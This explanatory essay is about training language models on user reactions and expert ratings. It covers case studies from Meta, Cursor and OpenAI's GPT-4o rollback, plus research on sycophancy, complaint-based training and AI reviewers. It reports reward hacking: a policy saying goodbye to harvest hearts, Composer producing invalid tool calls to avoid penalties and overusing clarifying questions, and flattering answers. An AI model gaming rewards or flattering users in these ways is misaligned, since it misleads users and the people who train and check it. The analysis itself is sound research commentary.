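A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. It is probably too narrow, because Meta assigned users to the versions at random but treated each prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

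People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and it repeated the farewell turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such reward hacking at the lower weight, but "bye" still became almost three times as common, and the model asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

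Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which has no fixed zero. The rise in safety violations is easier to interpret. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but both versions trained on hearts still broke the safety rules more often than the baseline. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

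### Why a second Meta team used signals only for ranking

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta product, AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained models to predict several user signals, including thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals correlated well with scores from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. But the researchers judged the signal models unsuitable as a direct reward because of four biases.

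Two of the biases come from the timing of reactions. Users often didn't react to a clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the signal model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model favoured flattery.

The remaining biases come from the conversation around the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the signal model could score the type of conversation instead of the response. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. These two biases should do less direct harm under GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt and so cancels any bonus they all share. But the biases can make a signal model look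 accurate when it has learned little about what makes one response better than another.

A failed release also made Nie and colleagues more cautious. During development, they checked how often a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version above the old one. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7%, but only 43.7% under a second reward model, trained on internal conversations. With real users, version 12 barely changed how many people engaged and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models' win rates, as a warning. The failure supports their caution about reward models in general, but it doesn't clearly show that thumbs or other reactions were at fault, because annotators' preferences supplied the main reward.

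They kept the predictions for thumbs-up and continued conversation as extra scores in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. A flawed score can still lead to the wrong choice, but only among those few responses. In direct optimisation, each update can move the policy further towards responses that the flawed score overrates.

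Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. But engagement is itself a user signal, and the tests don't show whether people benefited from chatting more. Nie and colleagues also tracked refusals, lecturing, emoji and the share of responses with a positive tone, which rose from about 45% to 60%. None of the measures they list would show whether the characters had become more flattering.

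### Accepted suggestions and kept edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do with the code it offers them. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and may show it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

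$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the policy learns to stay silent when acceptance is less likely than that.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, apparently without losing useful suggestions. Any model can raise its acceptance rate by showing only its safest suggestions, but it usually loses some useful ones. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. They would reject about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

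Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole requests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

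Both changes are small, and the post doesn't give the underlying rates or the uncertainty. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. An edit can stay in the code because it works or because nobody has looked at it again. Cursor and Meta are reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't check the results against the user data.

Jackson and colleagues explain in more detail what went wrong. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, the training process discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, whereas an invalid call carries no penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not do the same for invalid calls, so probability shifted toward invalid calls,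 and Composer began to produce them on tasks where it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

The second flaw involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a response without an edit couldn't lose points for bad code. Asking a question was therefore safer than attempting a risky edit, and nothing in the reward would eventually make another question the worse choice. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and stabilised it by changing the reward function. Giving zero for silence was right for Tab because the programmer hadn't asked for anything, but Composer's users had asked for work.

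Meta's signals discouraged clarifying questions, and Cursor's encouraged too many. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who want to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for code that fails when it runs, but much less plausible for flaws that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o rollback

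On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much is called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

In its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the weight of the thumbs score can be enough to change which answer is rewarded more. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one, while a thumbs model scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs score is added with a weight of 0.3,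 the frank answer wins by 0.05 points, but raising the weight to 0.5 makes the flattering answer win by the same margin.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a live test seemed to like the model. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Since those users may have liked the flattery itself, their approval couldn't show whether the testers were right.

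How much of the change came from the thumbs data is unknown. The update also altered how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### When people prefer flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers and how such answers affect them. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the writer of every post was at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

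Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person at fault, then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic answers | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
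|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A thumbs-up button would have recorded their approval but not their reluctance to apologise.

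The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. This test measured people's intentions, not their actions. No outsider had judged these conflicts either, so some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also compared only two kinds of answer, and part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic model making people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues' results show that users' approval can reward sycophancy, but they didn't train a model on the ratings, so the evidence linking this to training comes from cases such as the GPT-4o update.

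### Complaints in chat logs

A written complaint can be much more informative than a thumbs-down because it may say what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that over half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error, explained how to fix it or asked for missing details.

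Praise was rare and sometimes undesirable as a reward. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users gave it because a model had agreed to a harmful request. Refusals explained few of the complaints. Less than 3% of responses were refusals, and they were about equally common whether users praised, complained or did neither.

Finding feedback automatically was difficult. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

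Liu and colleagues then tested several ways of training on these conversations. The simplest made responses more likely if users had praised them and less likely if users had complained. In the other methods, the model learned to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, either to random prompts or to prompts that had led to complaints. In one version, GPT-4o-mini's input also included the complaint. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The two benchmarks use different scales.

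| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised responses | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

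Both models scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on answers that used the complaint, but they did much better on WildBench when trained on answers to random prompts. Training on LMSYS conversations also lowered the WildBench scores when the answers used the complaint, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest one explanation is that the models learned to guess at wishes the prompt didn't mention. During training, a model saw only the original request, paired with an answer that already took the later complaint into account. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on the vegan answer teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who ask only for pasta. Such guesses may help when a question is short and vague, but they do harm when the user has already said in detail what they want.

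### Improvements that judges miss

The pasta example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked a model to sort real complaints into those that should change the answer for everyone and those that reflected one user's wishes. The model put 47.9% in the first group. Using only that group, they had two models revise each of 1,000 real responses, once with the complaint and once without it.

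| Model revising the response | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen. The remaining cases include ties as well as wrong choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, underestimated user feedback because they relied on judges that often fail to recognize such fixes.

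The figures for real conversations depend on another model's verdict about whether a revision fixed the problem. When people checked 63 of these verdicts, their agreement with the model was low (kappa = 0.24). The researchers therefore also took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, so they knew what a correct revision had to change. On these answers, the model's verdicts agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.81). Feedback that explained the correction raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, though this gain is less impressive because the feedback stated the solution. A message saying only that something was wrong still added 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. When only the revision made with feedback had removed the planted error, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time for Gemini and 80.9%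 for Qwen.

Liu and colleagues earlier used a reward model to compare answers written with the user's complaint and answers written from scratch. On LMSYS, the answers that used the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model had just the original request, and 48% when it also had the complaint. A judge without information about what the user wanted can therefore badly underrate an answer that provides it. But even when the reward model had the complaint, the answers that used it showed no advantage.

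Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but they tested only revisions of existing answers. A complaint can clearly help repair the response it refers to. Whether training on complaints also improves answers to other people's requests is a harder problem, and the results are mixed.

### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on users' replies without a reward model or a rewritten answer. They show the model the conversation together with the user's next message and compute how likely it now finds each word fragment of the original response. The change gives each fragment its own advantage:

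$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the response, $y_i$ is fragment $i$ of the response, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for one word. Suppose seeing the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of "water" from 0.6 to 0.1. The advantages are then +0.12 and −1.79, so training reinforces "YES" and discourages the extra words. The GRPO update described earlier would have given every fragment the same advantage.

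Four models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a selected set of about 20,000. The other roughly 6,000 were excluded because they had no follow-up message, so users who left after the first answer, whether satisfied or annoyed, had no influence on the training. The table shows the results for the two Qwen models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
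|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

Two Olmo 3 models improved by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use language models as judges, so stylistic changes can affect their scores. IFEval is better evidence because programs check whether a response follows instructions, such as those about length or format. All four models improved on IFEval, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

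These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but the studies used different base models, training methods and benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Kleine Buening and colleagues used conversations in which the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models they trained. Training on users' reactions to a model's own answers might work better.

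Under idealised assumptions, the method provably increases whatever the user who replied was implicitly rewarding. This is useful when a user asks for a one-word answer or reports an error in code. But if a user is pleased that the model took her side in an argument, the update makes the model more likely to side with the next user too.

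## Editorial judgement mistaken for verification

An editor who reads a whole medical summary gives it far more thought than a user who taps a thumbs-up. Her approval can still mislead training if one person records it as a yes or no and another later takes the yes to mean "correct".

Suppose the summary has ten figures and six citations. The editor compares every figure with the tables in the source papers and opens four of the cited trials. She also decides that the draft covers the important results, gives the side effects enough space and reads well. One sentence seems a little strong to her, but she leaves it in and approves the draft.

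| Step | What people know | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The editor approves the draft | Which figures and citations she checked, what she thought of the rest, and which sentence she doubted | Nothing yet, because anyone can still ask her |
| The publishing system stores "approved: yes" | One editor accepted this version | Her reasons, her doubt, and the fact that she left two citations unopened |
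| An engineer exports the field as "correct: 1" | Nothing more than before | The fact that the value records a decision, and that a "no" may only mean that the draft was dull |
| A model earns a reward for predicting or winning approval | How closely the model matches this editor's decisions | Any way to tell whether it does so through accuracy or through style |

The damage can be large even when the editor is good at her job. Suppose she reads 100 drafts and rejects 5 for a wrong figure and 15 for dull writing or misplaced emphasis. After the export, all 20 count as incorrect, although 15 contain no error. A reward model that learned only her taste can reject those 15, accept everything else and agree with her on 95 of the 100 drafts, while missing every draft with a wrong figure. A developer who trusts the name of the field would conclude that the model detects errors with 95% accuracy.

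The editor checked the figures and four of the citations, and a colleague who repeated those checks should get the same result. She also judged importance, balance and style, on which an equally careful colleague could disagree without making a mistake. Her position gives her the authority to publish the draft, but her approval isn't evidence for each claim in it.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, similarly sort ten criteria used by scientific journals and conferences by whether a reviewer can establish the right answer at the time of the decision. They rate only one, completeness of reporting, as relatively reliable. For five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility, they consider the evidence limited, and they find no reliable standard for novelty, significance, clarity or fit with the venue. A model trained on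 old reviews therefore learns from past judgements rather than verified answers. They argue for this classification from review guidelines and earlier research, but other researchers have measured how much reviewers agree.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the results. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. Across all the papers, including those that both rejected, the committees disagreed on about 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

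These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices. The committees agreed more often than that, with a kappa of about one third, but a paper accepted by one still had close to an even chance of being rejected by the other.

Suppose a developer stores the first committee's decisions as labels for whether each paper is good, and trains a model that predicts them perfectly. In 2021, this model would have matched the second committee on 77% of the papers, mostly because both committees reject most papers. The second committee would have rejected half of the papers the model marked as good.

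A committee has to choose among many sound papers, so two committees may agree about which papers contain errors but disagree about which are most interesting. The experiments therefore don't show that half of the accepted papers contained errors. An acceptance combines judgements of soundness and interest, and nobody can separate the two from the decision alone.

### Rating one criticism at a time

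Kim and colleagues separated them. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and split the published reviews into single criticisms. They added reviews by three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro), each limited to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists with matching expertise spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

For each criticism, a scientist decided whether it was correct. If it was, she rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, she decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A second scientist independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers.

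| Question | Criticisms compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Gwet's AC1 also corrects agreement for chance but, unlike kappa, it assumes that chance produces little agreement when nearly all labels are the same. For correctness, estimated chance agreement is about 80% under kappa and about 20% under AC1, so the same ratings look poor by kappa and almost perfect by AC1.

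Both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms as correct. Of the other 165, they disagreed about roughly 129 and both rejected only about 36. So a scientist usually agreed when the other called a criticism correct, but usually disagreed when the other called it incorrect. They gave different ratings of significance in four cases out of ten, partly because they had three options instead of two. They also had no joint training, which might have brought their standards closer together.

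Separate ratings also showed a difference that a single verdict would have hidden. The scientists rated 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as correct, but only 82–86% of those from the AI models. But among the correct criticisms, they rated the models' as more significant. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, fully significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. A reward based on that combined figure would be higher for GPT-5.2, even though a larger share of its criticisms were rated incorrect.

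### Three models that share a standard

Kim and colleagues also had three newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. The models agreed with one another on significance far more than they agreed with the scientists.

| Who rated significance | Agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 59.9% | 0.44 |
| A scientist and a model | 54.0–64.5% | 0.43–0.55 |
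| Two models | 85.3–89.3% | 0.83–0.88 |

All three models had the same instructions, which told them to call any criticism significant if acting on it would genuinely help the paper. The agreement and AC1 figures together imply that the models put at least four-fifths of the criticisms in a single category. That category has to be "significant", because the scientists used the other two too rarely for the models to match them as often as they did. The last row therefore isn't good evidence that the models have found the right answer and the scientists are noisy.

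A judge that always answered "significant" would agree perfectly with a copy of itself and match the scientists about 55% of the time, because they gave that rating to about 55% of the criticisms they considered correct. The models matched the scientists only slightly more often, so much of the models' agreement with one another could come from a shared tendency to rate criticisms as significant. Kim and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of whether the models' standard or the scientists' is closer to the truth.

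A second opinion confirms the first only if it would probably have differed had the first been wrong. Kohli's nine models often failed this test because they tended to make the same mistakes. If the medical editor uses three models to check whether her summary covers the important results and all three outputs are yes, she learns little more than she would from one.

High agreement can also hide a serious weakness in checking facts. GPT-5.4 agreed with the scientists on correctness about 82% of the time. It rejected only 41 of the 743 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, but it accepted 13 of the roughly 36 that both had rejected. In one of those 13, an AI reviewer claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because relative amounts can't reveal absolute ones. The argument sounds expert, but the method included a correction for this problem. Using the model's verdicts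 as a reward would reward more than a third of such mistaken criticisms, although this estimate rests on very few cases.

### Preference labels treated as right answers

Developers make the editor's mistake in training when they build a generative reward model, a language model that compares two responses, writes a critique of them and then picks the better one. A common way to train it is to give it a reward of 1 if its choice matches the label in a preference dataset and 0 if it doesn't. Developers call this reward verifiable, and a program can check the match exactly, as it can with an answer to a mathematics problem. But the label records which response somebody preferred, so a match shows only that the model made the same choice as that person.

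Guesses also often earn the reward. A model that picks between two responses at random is right half the time, whereas a guessed answer to an open mathematics problem is almost always wrong. If the model writes four worthless critiques of the same pair, on average two will end in the "correct" choice, and the GRPO update will reinforce everything in those two.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made the correct choice but gave a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people also explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human ones. They report that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, although the rates they give for individual models are mostly higher: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44%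 for a small model built for this task. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

A model can't easily spot a flawed critique without the human explanation. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it directly judged 49 critiques that researchers had labelled by hand. It was right 86% of the time when it instead compared each critique's core arguments with the human's. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the reasons people gave contain information missing from the stored label.

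The researchers therefore added the reasons to the reward. A wrong choice still earns 0 and a correct choice earns 1, but a correct choice earns a bonus if the critique's core arguments overlap enough with the human's. The overlap depends on both how many of the human's arguments the critique includes and how many of the critique's arguments the human also made. Counting only the first led to reward hacking, presumably because a critique can list every possible fault. Two small models trained with the bonus chose the preferred response more often than models trained on labels alone. Few datasets contain written explanations, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the combined reward where explanations were missing.

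### Right choice, wrong reason

*R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, studies how a judge's flawed reasons affect a policy trained on its verdicts. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two responses, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained by that judge may learn to write lists. The paper calls a correct choice made for a flawed reason spurious correctness, and measures it as the share of correct choices whose reasons don't match a reference explanation.

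Two judges with nearly the same accuracy had very different effects when used to train a policy. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B matched 74.7% of the labels and Qwen3-14B matched 74.1%, but spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. One version earned a reward for matching the label, while the other earned it only if a separate model also found that its reasons agreed with the reference. They then used each judge to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy, which had averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks beforehand.

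| Judge | Labels matched on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Policy's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on labels only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on labels and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the judge on labels alone made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. Also rewarding its reasons improved both and produced the best policy. However, the judge trained on labels alone still produced a slightly better policy than the untrained judge, so spurious correctness (reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons) doesn't by itself determine how good the policy is.

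Lai and colleagues also report that label accuracy correlates only weakly with policy quality (0.37 on HelpSteer3), while a score that requires both the right choice and the right reasons correlates very strongly (0.95). Much of this contrast is due to RRM-32B. Across the six Qwen3 judges with published results, the correlations are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but label accuracy is a better predictor than the headline comparison suggests.

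For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations by combining the comments of several human raters. Most of the other datasets have only labels, so the researchers told Gemini which response had won and asked it to explain why. They also told it to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or formatting if it found no material difference. These explanations can't reveal that a label is wrong, because Gemini wrote them to fit the labels.

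Two people can also prefer the same response for different good reasons, and a comparison with one reference would penalise one of them. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely depart from the references, and they take this to suggest that the reasons are fairly objective. But this is again agreement among models, and Gemini 3 Pro, which has the lowest rate of spurious correctness, also wrote the references and did the grading. Human annotators provide some independent support, since Gemini's verdicts on 53 of Qwen3-14B's HelpSteer3 explanations closely matched theirs, with an F1 of 0.90. This is evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but not that the references it wrote for datasets without human comments are good.

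### Fiction and the votes of readers

A short story has no source table to check it against, and readers' reactions may be the only standard available. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

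Votes also depend on things other than the writing. To remove some of these influences, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they also balanced the lengths. Without this balancing, a reward model learned to prefer the longer story in most cases.

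The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, while reward models trained on readers' votes reached 78%. Fein and colleagues also trained a model to write out its reasons before choosing, imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, but it reached only 72%. Apparently, an explanation can be plausible without giving the reasons readers voted as they did.

To test whether the scores were informative outside Reddit, the researchers generated new stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They paired the stories their reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and 46 crowdworkers read the pairs without being told which was which. The crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the drop from 78% is unsurprising, because the crowdworkers may disagree with one another and AI stories may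 differ less in quality than Reddit stories do. But a developer who had labelled the votes "good writing" would have expected a much higher figure.

Votes are a reasonable reward for a model that writes for the voters, just as patients' choices are a reasonable reward for clarity. In that case, the 78% measures how well a model predicts one forum's taste, which doesn't require treating the winning story as correct.

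### What experts catch, and narrower rewards for AI reviewers

Expert judgement is still useful as a signal because experts notice errors that no program tests for. One reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues objected that a paper had tested its predictions on only 20 of about 1,000 ionic liquids, and asked for tests on at least 20% of them, with all the main types represented. No program checks whether a sample is big enough for the claim it supports, but both scientists who assessed the objection accepted it.

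Some expert judgements also contain a check that anyone can repeat. One AI reviewer's criticism was that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in its climate models. The scientist who rated this criticism replied that lines 489–496 describe the correction, and a reader can look up those lines. Another AI reviewer's criticism was that a particle-physics paper should publish its fitting parameters. A specialist called this irrelevant because particle-physics collaborations keep them internally. Her reply depends on knowing the field's customs, and a scientist who thinks those customs should change could reasonably disagree.

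Earlier attempts to train AI reviewers mostly rewarded them for writing reviews that resembled human ones, or for giving similar overall scores. This treats one reviewer's selection of points as the correct one. Kim and colleagues found that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. About the same share of the AI models' criticisms matched no human one, so a reward for resemblance gives no credit for them, even though the scientists rated 82% of them as correct.

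Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, narrow the question. Their reviewer assesses only whether a paper's claims have enough support, not whether the paper is interesting or clear. A criticism counts as sound if its premises are correct according to the paper or to knowledge in the field, and as substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim. The reward combines precision, the share of the model's criticisms that are both sound and substantive, with recall, the share of good reference criticisms that it also makes:

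$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the model makes five criticisms, three of them good, and covers two of ten reference criticisms. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.2, and the reward is 0.3. A valid criticism that nobody else made increases precision but not recall.

The references come from 989 conference submissions and 23,215 criticisms. Human reviewers wrote about 62% of the criticisms, and a language model wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 rated 45% of the criticisms as not sound and 27% as both sound and substantive. If its ratings are right, a model that learned to imitate whole reviews would learn many bad criticisms along with the good ones.

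To test those ratings, three experts independently assessed 226 criticisms of seven papers. The table gives the average correlation between their scores, where 1 means identical rankings.

| What they rated | Two experts | An expert and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Link to a main claim | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| Severity | 0.557 | 0.563 |
| Both sound and substantive | 0.597 | 0.624 |

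Experts agreed somewhat more on the narrower question of whether a criticism was sound than on how severe it was, but even their soundness scores were far from interchangeable. GPT-5.4's scores matched an expert's about as well as another expert's did, so it can substitute for one rater but can't serve as a verifier.

After training, a four-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones on held-out papers from the same conference. It also improved on four other benchmarks, including reviews of code and legal contracts. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels and was also the main grader, so part of the gain on the conference papers may reflect what GPT-5.4 accepts. Ryu and colleagues report that the method also works with a different grader, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain.

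The soundness part of this reward comes closest to verification, because a reader can check the paper to see whether a premise such as "the paper never corrects for this bias" is true. During training, however, a reward model does this check, and no person confirms the result. Severity remains an expert's opinion, even when a model scores it from 0 to 3.

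## Preparing feedback for use as a reward: record format, review and calibration

The medical editor's approval became misleading because the publishing system recorded only a "yes". To avoid this, a developer has to decide what to record before anyone starts rating.

### What to record

Each record should hold one answer to one question. It should include the exact text and its version, the question as the reviewer read it, her identity and expertise, what she could see, her answer and her reason. It should also include a label for how she reached the answer. "Checked" means she followed a procedure anyone could repeat, such as comparing a figure with a table. "Judged" means she applied a standard that takes expertise, and "preferred" means she chose what she liked better.

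| Field | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Summary 412 | Summary 412, version 3, sentence 7, with its text |
| Question | Missing | Does the cited trial support this sentence, for the same patients and the same outcome? |
| Reviewer | Missing | Reviewer 8, cardiologist, didn't work on the summary |
| What she could see | Missing | The sentence and the full trial paper, but no other ratings |
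| Answer | Correct: 1 | No |
| Reason | Missing | The trial measured blood pressure, and the sentence is about strokes |
| How she reached it | Missing | Judged |

The editor's single approval becomes about twenty records in this format. The ten figures are marked "checked", the four citations she opened and the draft's balance are marked "judged", and the style is marked "preferred". The two citations she never opened are marked "not examined", which training must not treat as approval. If the writer later changes a sentence, the editor's answer stays attached to the earlier version.

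The format as a whole is good practice, but no training experiment supports it. Some of its fields have better support. For example, GPT-5 mini was much better at spotting flawed critiques when it had people's written reasons.

### A format that training can use

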